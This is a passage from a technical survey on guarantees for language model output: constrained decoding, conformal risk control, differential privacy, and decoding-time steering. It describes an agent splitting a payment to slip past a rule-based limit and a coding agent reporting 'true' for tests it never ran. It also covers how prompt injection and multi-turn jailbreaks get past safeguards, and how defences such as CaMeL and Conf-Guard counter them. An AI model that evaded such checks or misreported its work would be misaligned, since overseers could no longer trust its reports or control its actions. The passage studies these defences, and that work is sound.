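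The number of tokens needed to finish an output depends on its format. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) tested a similar check on models that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning. The paper reports that closing an interrupted graph took at most eight tokens in one notation and up to 40 in another. The check completed every graph within the limit, but generation took 30 to 40 per cent longer than without constraints.

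Another exception is the dead end, an unfinished text that no continuation can make valid. An exact mask never leads into one. A mask that saves compute by checking only that the automaton has a next move might, so developers first delete every state from which the automaton can't reach an accepting state. The vocabulary can also create a dead end if the rule requires a certain character next and no token begins with it.

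Tokens also don't correspond one-to-one with the symbols of a grammar. A JSON grammar treats "true" as one symbol, but a model may write it as "tru" and "e", or write two closing brackets as a single token. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) handles this by representing the conversion from tokens to characters as an automaton, which can then be chained to the automaton for the rule.

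That makes the output valid, but it may still be unusual. In an example from *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024), a model under a mask spells "racecar" as "r", "a", "ce", "car", although its training text would have had "race", "car". The model then has to continue from the kind of token sequence it rarely saw in training. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) describes a case where such splitting made an output about 40 per cent longer in tokens.

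Finally, the software may have bugs. Fast checkers are intricate, and Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, describe an earlier evaluation in which published checkers blocked valid tokens, looped forever or crashed. They used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove two properties of a checker called GreatGramma. After any text that can still be extended to a valid one, it permits exactly the tokens that keep a valid result possible, and it permits the end marker exactly when the text is already valid.

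The attempt exposed a bug in the published design. Under a rule that permits "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on, the automaton returns to its start state after "ab". The original design always let the text end in that state, even though "ab" is incomplete. Bhat and colleagues fixed this by adding a separate start state.

Their theorem has four main conditions: the automata have no dead ends, every individual character is also a token, no grammar symbol is empty, and some whitespace character always ends a symbol and otherwise has no effect. They proved that a small version of JSON meets all four. Python and YAML may not, because their indentation carries meaning. The theorem also takes the automata as given, so it guarantees only that the output follows the grammar the developer wrote, even if that grammar is wrong.

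A related problem is that a decoding engine can accept a JSON schema, which specifies the fields and data types an object must have, but skip any requirement it can't handle. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) distinguishes the schemas that an engine accepts without an error from those that its output follows, and an engine that skips requirements will do well only on the first count.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

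An exact mask guarantees valid output, but not that valid outputs appear in the proportions the model would give them. Suppose a model begins with "a" 90 per cent of the time and with "b" 10 per cent. Only 1 per cent of its continuations after "a" satisfy the rule, while all of its continuations after "b" do. Both openings can lead to a valid text, so the mask doesn't change their probabilities, and the output still begins with "a" 90 per cent of the time.

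If the model instead writes 1,000 texts freely and we discard the invalid ones, 9 of the 900 that begin with "a" remain, along with all 100 that begin with "b". So 9 of the 109 valid texts, or about 8 per cent, begin with "a". Masking produces this opening about eleven times as often as it should.

The correct distribution is the tilted one from the RLHF formula, with a reward of zero for valid texts and minus infinity for the rest. W(s), the quantity that corrects each token's probability, is then the chance that the base model would finish s validly. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this chance expected future grammaticality in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, and point out that masking replaces it with 1 wherever it is above zero. In the example, masking treats a 1 per cent chance of finishing validly as certainty.

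KL divergence can measure the effect. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that each step adds the negative logarithm of the total probability of the tokens the mask allows. If all the invalid texts after "a" become invalid at the next token, masking produces a divergence of 0.9 × log(100), or 4.14. The smallest divergence that any always-valid method could achieve is log(1/0.109), or 2.22.

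Park and colleagues demonstrated the distortion on Mixtral-8x7B. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it wrote about 90 per cent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit strings that begin with 1. Every output satisfied the grammar, but only 30 per cent ended in 1. The model began with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then forced it to write 00000.

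### Repairs and their costs

Rejection sampling, the method used above to find the correct answer, is exact. In the example it takes about nine attempts on average (1/0.109), but the number grows without limit as valid texts become rarer. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces the number of wasted attempts by recording invalid beginnings and never drawing them again, and its samples remain exact.

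Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and learns from its own outputs. It first assumes that every viable beginning has a 100 per cent chance of ending validly. After each sample, it lowers these estimates along the text according to how much probability the mask removed. In the example, after one sample that begins with "a", ASAp finds that 99 per cent of the probability after "a" belongs to invalid continuations. It lowers the estimate for "a" to 0.01, which gives the next sample the correct 8 per cent chance of beginning with "a".

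Park and colleagues prove that the estimates are never too low and that they converge to the true values as the number of samples grows, but the proof doesn't bound how long this takes. A text can go wrong in an enormous number of places, and ASAp detects only those next to the texts it has already generated. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that with that many possible errors, ASAp becomes about as slow as discarding whole texts.

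Park and colleagues' tests support this. They drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems, and on some the distribution had barely improved by the end. On one programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct solutions, while masking produced only 12. On another, ASAp produced 69 and masking 363, because masking's distortion happened to favour the most likely answer.

Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed writing several texts in parallel instead. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed the idea for code and other formal languages. Each unfinished text, called a particle, carries a weight, and the program repeats three steps:

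1. It extends every particle by one token under the mask.
2. It multiplies each weight by the share of probability that the mask left standing, and by the result of any slower check, such as running the code written so far.
3. It redraws the set of particles in proportion to their weights, so that promising ones are copied and others disappear.

With ten particles in the example, typically nine begin with "a" and one with "b". At the next token, the weights of the nine "a" particles are multiplied by 0.01, which leaves them with 0.09 of a total weight of 1.09, the correct 8 per cent. But in 35 per cent of runs no particle begins with "b", so the output must begin with "a". Averaged over all runs, the output begins with "a" about 39 per cent of the time with ten particles and about 10 per cent with 50.

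So the distribution is correct only in the limit of many particles. Loula and colleagues note that the number needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the correct distribution and the one used to propose tokens. The output follows the grammar with any number of particles, because the mask still applies. The slower checks rarely add more than about 30 milliseconds per token, not counting the time spent generating the extra text.

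In tests by Loula and colleagues, correcting the distortion mattered less than the extra checks did. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that translated questions into database queries was right 53 per cent of the time unaided, 56 per cent with a mask, 60 per cent with corrected weights and 62 per cent with the full method. In stating an agent's goal in a formal language, the mask raised accuracy only from 6 to 9 per cent and corrected weights added nothing. The full method, which also simulated the agent's plan to see whether it achieved the stated goal, reached 42 per cent. They suggest that masking may do less harm in such tasks than in ordinary prose.

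Ctrl-G uses a second, much simpler model to look ahead. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model's output. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a limited number of hidden states and emits a token from each, so the probabilities of its future tokens depend only on its current state. It generates poor text as a result, but a program can calculate exactly how likely its remaining tokens are to satisfy a rule. Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's probability for each possible next token by the hidden Markov model's probability of satisfying the rule after that token.

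The output always satisfies the rule, because any token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy gets a factor of zero. The calculation covers a fixed length, so truncation isn't a problem. But the proportions of different outputs are only as accurate as the simple model's imitation of the language model. If the simple model put the chance of a valid ending after "a" at 2 per cent instead of 1, the output would begin with "a" 15 per cent of the time.

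On a test in which GPT-2 had to write a sentence containing several given words, Ctrl-G satisfied the rule every time, while FUDGE, which steers with a classifier, did so 47 per cent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a sentence ending in "in the park", plain masking stuck the phrase onto unrelated text, while Ctrl-G wrote about a man and a woman walking there. Ctrl-G's computation grows with the size of the rule's automaton and with the square of the number of hidden states. The rule must also fit a finite automaton of manageable size, which excludes deeply nested formats.

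A recent alternative does the extra work during training instead of generation. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt the model to the grammar, which raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over masking alone without slowing generation. The mask still guarantees validity, but this method changes the base model's weights and requires a well-designed reward.

### Rules outside the decoder

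Developers can also impose rules on finished text or on an agent's actions. The oldest kind is the blocklist, a list of forbidden words or phrases. If a program withholds every finished answer that contains a listed word or phrase, none of them reaches the user. This guarantee is exact, but it doesn't cover synonyms, misspellings or translations.

Blocking phrases during generation is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues build a finite automaton that requires a phrase to appear, using the phrase's usual tokens. This works because the phrase only has to be written one way. Negating the automaton turns the requirement into a ban, but the model can still write the forbidden words from smaller tokens. A ban has to cover every way of splitting the phrase into tokens, which can be done by defining it on characters and adding the step from tokens to characters, as for grammars.

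For agents, the important outputs are actions, such as sending an email or paying a bill. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a language for writing rules about these actions, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might apply whenever the agent makes a payment, check whether the amount exceeds a limit, and if so require the user's confirmation.

Such a rule guarantees that no payment above the limit goes through unconfirmed, provided that every payment passes through the checker and the checker reads the amount correctly. It doesn't stop an agent from splitting one large payment into several small ones, unless another rule covers that. *AgentSpec* can also respond by having the agent re-examine its own decision, but then the outcome depends on the model again.

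CaMeL, also from 2025, defends agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. It treats the model as a black box and doesn't try to recognise malicious text. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on using it in companies, the agent's plan is a program in a restricted form of Python, and a separate layer checks each tool call against a policy that depends on where the data came from. For instance, a policy could forbid sending company files to any address found on a web page.

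An attacker can't override such a policy with injected text, because the checker doesn't follow instructions in the text. The guarantee therefore holds even against new kinds of injection, as long as the labels that record each piece of data's origin are correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that they may not always be, because features inherited from Python, such as errors that change which step runs next, prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. The policy also doesn't check whether data is true. If a poisoned document leads the model to write a false summary, a policy that permits sending summaries to a colleague will allow that one to be sent.

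### "Almost surely safe" decoding

Some work aims to extend such proofs from formats to safety. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a decoding method, InferenceGuard, with a theorem that its answers are safe "almost surely", which in mathematics means with probability one.

A constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice under a limit, can describe how a language model writes an answer. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. A task cost at the end measures how unhelpful the answer is. A safety cost, which is never negative, can arise at any token. The usual aim is to minimise the average task cost while keeping the average total safety cost below a budget d. But this allows some answers to go far over budget if others stay well under it.

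To rule this out, Ji and colleagues add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d, and each token updates it:

new z = (z − safety cost of the token) / γ

Here γ is a discount factor of at most 1, which makes costs later in the answer count for less. Once z reaches zero, the task cost becomes infinite. The theorem follows because a policy with any positive probability of using up the budget has an infinite average cost, so a policy with a finite average cost stays within budget with probability one.

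The theorem assumes that a policy with finite cost exists, meaning one that always stays within the budget. It describes the best possible policy, which InferenceGuard only approximates. InferenceGuard searches block by block, as the best version of Controlled Decoding does, with a limited number of samples. It replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one, and where it can't measure costs on unfinished text, it uses a trained network to predict whether the answer will end within budget. If every candidate exceeds the budget, InferenceGuard may still have to return one.

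Every test answer stayed within budget with Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained for safety, but only 91.04 per cent did with Alpaca-7B, which had no such training. The theorem's ideal policy would never exceed the budget.

Ji and colleagues take the safety cost from a model trained to judge text and measure success with that same cost, so even a perfect score would not show that the outputs are harmless. If the model assigns no cost to a set of dangerous instructions, they use up none of the budget and count as safe under both the theorem and the test. Jailbreaks are an obvious way to look for such errors, but Ji and colleagues leave them to future work, along with whether the guarantees would still hold.

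A simple program could guarantee, for any model and any prompt, that no answer exceeds a budget on a learned cost. It would score each finished answer and replace any that exceeds the budget with a fixed refusal already known to be within it. InferenceGuard also searches for helpful answers within the budget. Neither approach makes the cost model better at recognising harm.

### What a rule can express

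Even without a learned cost function, output can also satisfy a constraint and still be wrong. Willard and Louf asked GPT-2 what year Noam Chomsky was born and required the answer to be 19 followed by two digits. The model wrote 1952, which fits the pattern, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found the same division in five small models that had to produce JSON. Without constraints, 79 to 100 per cent of outputs matched the required schema, depending on the model. With masking, all of them did. Masking corrected missing fields and numbers written as text, but not failures to follow the instruction, such as leaving out a tool call. The proofs don't show how format constraints affect answer quality more generally, which has to be measured by experiment.

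Checkable properties go beyond format. A program can test whether code runs, whether a database query uses columns that exist, or whether a mathematical proof written in a language like Lean is correct. In each case, someone has stated in advance exactly what counts as success, and a program can decide whether the output meets that standard. Because the check examines only the model's output, it still works when the inputs are unfamiliar or hostile, and even when further training changes the model, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

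No one has yet written "not deceptive" as a rule of this sort. Whether a statement deceives depends on the facts, what information the model had, and what the reader will conclude, none of which can be determined from the words alone. A developer can train a classifier to estimate deception, or build one from written principles, and block every answer above a certain score. As with InferenceGuard, this guarantees that those answers are blocked, but not that the scores are correct. If a coding agent has to report its work as a JSON object with a field for whether the tests passed, a mask can ensure that the field is there and contains either "true" or "false". But the object is still valid JSON if the agent writes "true" without ever running the tests.

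## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

People can judge whether answers are harmful even though no one can define "harmful" as a formal grammar. Judging a sample of a steered model's answers gives a likely upper bound on how often the model fails. The bound applies to the failure rate, so any particular answer could still be harmful. There is also a small chance that the sample was misleading and the true rate is above the bound.

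### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a developer draws 299 prompts independently and at random from those that users send, and reviewers find no violation in the model's answers. If the model violated the policy on 1 per cent of prompts, the probability of this result would be

0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495

A model with a violation rate of 1 per cent or more would pass the test without a violation less than 5 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the developer can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below 1 per cent. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the test is, not the probability that this particular model's rate is below 1 per cent. If reviewers find one violation, they need 473 prompts in total to reach the same conclusion. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they need about three million prompts without a violation.

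A rate just under 1 per cent still allows almost 10,000 violations in a million answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing the unwanted answer, which can be above zero even if the model nearly always refuses. They then fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to more prompts.

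They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and it was too low 34 per cent of the time. The prediction is a useful warning, but it is an extrapolation rather than a bound. It also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution.

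### Choosing a threshold

A developer usually also has to choose a setting, such as the score above which a filter blocks an answer. Trying many settings and keeping one that passes invalidates the calculation above. If 20 settings all had a violation rate of 1 per cent and the developer tested each on a separate set of 299 prompts, at least one would pass with a probability of 64 per cent.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat this as testing many hypotheses at once. For each setting, they test the hypothesis that its risk is above a tolerated level α. They compute a p-value, an upper bound on the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if that hypothesis were true. For 299 prompts without a violation and an α of 1 per cent, their formula gives 0.99²⁹⁹. The simplest correction for testing many settings divides the permitted 5 per cent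 chance of error equally among them. With 20 settings, each gets 0.25 per cent, and certifying one takes 597 prompts without a violation instead of 299.

It is often cheaper to fix an order in advance, for instance from the most cautious setting to the least, and stop at the first one that fails. Each test can then use the full 5 per cent. To certify any bad setting, the procedure would have to pass the first bad one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent. Either way, the guarantee is

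P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where λ̂ is the chosen setting, R its true risk and δ the permitted chance of a misleading sample. The risk can be the average of any loss between 0 and 1, not only a violation rate.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a simpler rule with a weaker guarantee. It picks the least cautious threshold for which

(total loss on the n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

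Here B is the largest possible loss, which the rule assigns to the next case in advance. The proof assumes that the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so its expected loss is their average. The rule keeps that average at or below α whatever the next case's actual loss. The proof also requires that the loss never rise when the threshold becomes more cautious.

With 299 cases and an α of 1 per cent, conformal risk control allows two violations, whereas learn then test allows none. Conformal risk control allows more because it only keeps the expected loss below α on average over the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. If the filter's scores vary continuously, about 42 per cent of those samples produce a threshold with a true violation rate above 1 per cent. Learn then test limits that share to 5 per cent.

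Both guarantees also average over prompts, so a model that always fails on one topic can meet a 1 per cent limit if that topic makes up less than 1 per cent of prompts.

Conformal risk control requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Learn then Test assumes independent draws from one source, which are always exchangeable. Neither method requires knowledge of the language model or the distribution of prompts. The guarantee holds even if the filter is bad, but the threshold then blocks nearly everything.

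### Jailbreaks and factual errors

An attacker can spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a program that scores the conversation after every turn and ends it when the score falls below a threshold set by conformal calibration. The calibration uses only malicious conversations, labeled to show where the model first complied. For a chosen γ, the method guarantees that at most a fraction 1 − γ of attacks succeed.

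The guarantee requires only whole conversations to be exchangeable, so an attacker may adapt from one message to the next. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could meet this condition by hiring randomly chosen teams to attack the model. They found no violation of the guarantee in 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and type of check. The guarantee holds for any number of calibration conversations, but with fewer than 19 and a γ of 95 per cent, the program must end every conversation before the first answer.

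The drawback is that the program also ends some harmless conversations. When it stopped 5 per cent of these, between 3.4 and 47.2 per cent of attacks still produced a harmful answer, depending on the dataset. The highest rate was for prompts written by human attackers and sent to a model instructed to comply. Guaranteeing a 95 per cent block rate there would mean stopping far more than 5 per cent of harmless conversations. The attacked model itself produced the labels that define success, with some manual checking.

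*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses learn then test to choose settings for a decoding method. A guardrail model checks each claim as the language model completes it, and the program regenerates any claim that looks unsafe. Kang and colleagues set the tolerated risk at 0.10, and every configuration they tested stayed below it, even on prompts with suffixes optimised to jailbreak the model. But the risk is the guardrail model's own estimate that an answer is unsafe, so the guarantee, like InferenceGuard's, does not cover harm that the guardrail misses. Other decoding methods, such as LARA, also tune their settings on calibration data, but tuning gives a bound only when the choice follows a rule like the two above.

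A common approach to factual accuracy splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those below a calibrated threshold. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) states the guarantee: with probability at least 1 − α, every remaining claim is factual. An empty answer also meets this guarantee. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead calibrates the sampling distribution so that the model generates reliable answers directly, which avoids having to repair the gaps left by deleted claims.

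Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out how often a system must decline to answer. If the model's error rate is μ and the target is α, any valid method has to decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the inputs. On one set of factual questions, the models that Kotte tested were wrong 80 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such questions, even a perfect filter could release only the 20 right answers and two wrong ones if errors are to stay below 10 per cent, so it would have to decline the other 78. Better statistics can't lower this figure. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets of up to 20 per cent, and the best of three statistical methods could certify only 80 of them.

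### When use differs from calibration

The 1 per cent bound from 299 clean prompts applies only to the distribution those prompts came from. If some kinds of prompt are up to 50 times more common in use than in calibration, the bound weakens from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, because all the failures might be among those prompts. For example, a model that always fails on coding tasks could still meet the 1 per cent bound if these tasks make up less than 1 per cent of calibration prompts. If it is later used as a coding assistant and half its prompts are coding tasks, it fails at least half the time. To keep the bound at 1 per cent despite a 50-fold shift, the developer would have to show a failure rate below 0.02 per cent in calibration, which takes about 15,000 clean prompts.

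A developer who knows how the mix of prompts will change can do better. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a weighted form of exchangeability, in which each case counts in proportion to how much commoner it is in use than in calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended conformal risk control in the same way. If wᵢ is the weight of a calibration case and w that of the new case, the condition on the threshold becomes

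(Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ + w × B) / (Σ wᵢ + w) ≤ α

Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration prompts are coding tasks, but half of the prompts in use will be. Each coding prompt gets a weight of 50 (0.5/0.01), and each of the others a weight of about 0.5 (0.5/0.99), so the weights still add up to 1,000. When a new coding prompt arrives, the rule adds its weight of 50 as a failure, so even with no violations in calibration the left-hand side is 50/1,050, or 4.8 per cent. That exceeds a 1 per cent target, so the rule falls back on the most cautious threshold. Reweighting keeps the guarantee valid, but ten coding tasks are too few to justify a less cautious threshold for coding prompts.

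The guarantee also requires that a given prompt be as likely to cause a failure in use as it was in calibration. Fine-tuning the model or giving it new tools breaks this condition. A kind of prompt that never occurred in calibration would need an infinite weight. Developers can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell new prompts from calibration prompts, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate those estimates are.

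The guarantee does not hold against an adversary who chooses prompts after calibration, because it assumes that the next prompt is drawn at random. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that standard reweighting needs a new distribution that is fixed in advance and independent of the calibration data. If an attacker probes the finished system and adapts to its answers, the resulting prompts meet neither condition. Even an attacker who sends 299 random prompts to a model that fails on exactly 1 per cent of such prompts has a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one failure.

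A guarantee can cover attacks that the developer lists beforehand. Angelopoulos and colleagues define the loss on each calibration case as the worst result over a fixed set of changes to the input, and the usual rule limits this worst-case loss. For a language model, the set might be 20 known jailbreak templates. The developer would have to run all 20 on every calibration prompt, and the guarantee wouldn't cover attacks outside the set.

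Experiments with real shifts have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues calibrated Conf-Guard on ten attack strategies and tested it on three others. The guarantee usually held, but it failed with some classifiers. Kotte applied thresholds from one dataset to another where the model's error rate was above the target, and the thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusts the threshold as it runs also missed in 14. A monitor given the correct answer to every question certified none of the 16, which was correct, but few deployed systems get such feedback.

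### A comparable guarantee for training data

Sampling can also test a data filter. If a developer reads 299 random documents from a filtered corpus and finds none on the forbidden subject, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the documents are on it. In a corpus of 100 million documents, almost a million could still be on the subject, and the bound doesn't limit what a model might learn from them.

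Differential privacy does limit the effect of data on the trained model. It applies to training procedures that involve randomness, and *Differentially Private Language Models for Secure Data Sharing* (2022) gives the standard definition. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set Z of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ Z) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ Z) + δ

M is the training procedure, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions, unrelated to the δ of learn then test. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. Suppose ε is 2 and training without a particular record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a model that reveals a particular phone number. With the record, the chance is at most e² (about 7.4) times as high, plus δ. This guarantee holds for every record and every way of examining the model. Later fine-tuning can't weaken the guarantee unless someone trains on the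 record again.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained entirely with differential privacy. At each step, the program computes how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The shrinking limits each example's influence, and the noise hides what remains. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

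Information that appears in several sequences gets much less protection. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) notes that a guarantee for one example extends to a group at the cost of a larger ε. For ten related sequences, applying the inequality ten times raises ε from 2 to 20 and the factor from 7.4 to e²⁰, about 485 million. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of learning some fact without the ten sequences, the upper bound on its chance with them would be 485, which is no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1.

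*Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (2020) leaves δ unchanged for a group, but δ also grows when the differential privacy inequality is applied repeatedly. With VaultGemma's figures, δ reaches 0.8 per cent for ten sequences and exceeds 1 at 13, at which point the inequality no longer limits anything. Calculating the bound directly for groups might make it tighter, but it would have to cover thousands of documents to apply to a subject such as virology.

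Repetition in the training data has the same effect. Google's sampling could put a document into the training mix up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee. For seven copies of one sequence, the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that differential privacy is a poor fit for language because private information doesn't stay within one record. Several people may write about the same secret, including people it doesn't concern. Differential privacy is an even worse fit for keeping a subject out of a model, because a model trained with it can still learn general patterns and knowledge about the world. *VaultGemma* presents this as an advantage, but that knowledge would include any dangerous subject on which many documents agree.

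Google also tested the model for memorisation, using about a million samples of its training text. It gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether the next 50 tokens it generated matched the original. Google detected no exact or approximate memorisation, while every earlier Gemma model had shown some. The samples were spread evenly over the training sources, so the test is weaker evidence about passages that recur many times, which a model could memorise without violating the guarantee.

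The protection makes models less capable. VaultGemma answered 11 per cent of the questions in a trivia test correctly, against 40 per cent for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without this protection. Google compares VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that, on average, 39.5 per cent of what VaultGemma wrote on scientific topics was factually correct, against 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3 1B. The two models also differ in their training recipes, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

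In principle, a developer could treat all the documents on a subject as a single record. The noise would then have to hide the influence of the whole subject, and it would probably obscure much else. Filtering achieves the same independence without noise. The model never trains on the documents that the filter removes, so ε is zero for them. This guarantee doesn't cover documents that the filter missed or what the model can work out from the rest, and it doesn't limit how easily someone could teach the model the subject later.

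## Experiments comparing decoding-time steering with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning and decoding can optimize the same reward from the same base model, so researchers can compare how much each gains at a given KL divergence from that model. In the published comparisons, decoders that choose among complete answers or long blocks usually come close to fine-tuning and sometimes beat it. Decoders that adjust one token at a time usually do worse on helpfulness. All of these decoders depend on accurate scores, and with a poor reward model, more steering can make answers worse.

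### Controlled Decoding against RLHF and best-of-n

Mudgal and colleagues tested Controlled Decoding on PaLM 2-XXS, a very small Google model, and fine-tuned a second copy of it as the prefix scorer. The three tasks were writing longer replies to Reddit conversations, writing more helpful and harmless replies to them, and summarising Reddit posts. In the length task, the reward was the logarithm of the number of tokens, so a higher reward always meant a longer reply. The other two tasks used reward models trained on human preferences. The researchers then used a larger model, PaLM 2-L, to measure how often the steered answer was better than the base model's.

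They compared the decoders with PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm most closely associated with RLHF), DPO, and IPO (a variant of DPO with extra regularisation), all of which train the model's weights, using the same rewards. They varied the strength of each method and plotted the results against KL divergence up to 10, beyond which the models showed clear signs of overfitting.

In the length experiment, the blockwise version of Controlled Decoding matched best-of-n and beat all three training methods. It also needed far fewer samples than best-of-n. Choosing among 6 candidates for each block gave about the same length and divergence as choosing among 50 complete answers. The upper bound on divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, helps explain this. It is 0.96 for n = 6 and adds up over the blocks, so it reaches 2.88 for an answer of three blocks, close to the 2.93 for a single choice among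 50 answers.

The token-by-token version beat the training methods on length too, but it was little better than them in helpfulness and harmlessness. The blockwise version did far better than PPO and IPO on that task, and it beat IPO on summaries. It did not match best-of-n on either task.

The prefix scorer's weakness is probably part of the reason, since best-of-n doesn't use the scorer. On pairs of answers that people had compared, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, the reward model picked the preferred answer 71 per cent of the time and the prefix scorer 63 per cent.

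The comparison favours decoding because these decoders generate several candidates per prompt, while a trained model generates one answer. To correct for this, Mudgal and colleagues also gave the DPO model best-of-n with the same number of samples. Blockwise decoding still did better on length with 4, 8 and 16 samples. On helpfulness and harmlessness, they added blockwise decoding and best-of-n separately to the DPO model, with 4 samples each, and the two combinations performed equally well. Blockwise decoding still has the practical advantage that it can show the user each block of up to 32 tokens once it is chosen, whereas best-of-n must finish every candidate first.

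Decoding-time steering also made the goal easy to change. Steering towards helpfulness made replies longer, so the researchers added a length penalty during decoding. This returned replies to their usual length but lowered the win rate.

### Guiding a different model

A prefix scorer predicts how one particular base model will finish its answers, so replacing that model could make the predictions wrong. Mudgal and colleagues moved their length scorer to PaLM 2-S and their helpfulness scorer to PaLM 2-XS without retraining them. Both performed about as well as best-of-n on the new model. The helpfulness scorer also worked on a version of the original model fine-tuned with DPO. At a total divergence of about 5, half of it from DPO, the DPO model with the scorer needed 8 candidates per block to match the original model with 32.

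These changes are mild, because the new base models belong to the same family as the old one and DPO had pushed the model towards the same reward. The results are weak evidence about models from other developers or models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

Guidance across model families is much less predictable. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) studies Nudging, a method in which a small chat model supplies the next token whenever a larger pretrained model gives its most likely token a probability below 0.4. The small models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the large ones 8 or 9 billion, and they came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

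Llama 3.1 8B solved 11 of 100 school mathematics problems on its own, 27 with guidance from Qwen and 59 with guidance from Gemma. The fine-tuned chat version of the same Llama model solved 87. But Gemma's guidance lowered Llama's score on TruthfulQA, which tests factual accuracy, from 58 to 45 per cent. When both models came from the Qwen family, guidance lowered performance on all six benchmarks.

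Results tended to be worse when the small model intervened more often, especially when it did so on more than 20 per cent of tokens. Gan and colleagues suggest that a bad suggestion leaves the large model more uncertain about what follows, which triggers further suggestions. But limiting interventions to 15 per cent of tokens lowered accuracy in all four pairs they tested, in one case from 67 to 58 per cent, because the limit also removed good suggestions.

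BlendIn, the paper's own method, averages the two models' probabilities and gives more weight to the more confident model. It improved some scores by up to 50 per cent on samples of 100 questions, although the largest gain was from 10 to 15 correct answers. On the full test sets it gained between 0 and 2 percentage points, and the gains were not consistently significant. The paper also reports two different accuracies for BlendIn with default settings when Qwen guides Llama on the full mathematics test, 29 per cent in one table and 12 per cent in another. The contrast between good and bad pairs is therefore more trustworthy than BlendIn's advantage.

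The method requires no training, but both models have to be in memory. The small model intervened on 9 to 35 per cent of tokens, depending on the model pair and the task.

### A safety limit tuned on a calibration set

With a single reward, a developer has to decide in advance how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, set this trade-off from data. Their method, LARA, uses one model to estimate helpfulness r and another to estimate harm c, and scores each answer by

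r − λ × c

The developer sets a limit on the average harm score. LARA then searches for the smallest λ that meets this limit on a set of calibration prompts. A larger λ never raises the expected harm of the optimal policy, so the search can repeatedly halve the range of possible values.

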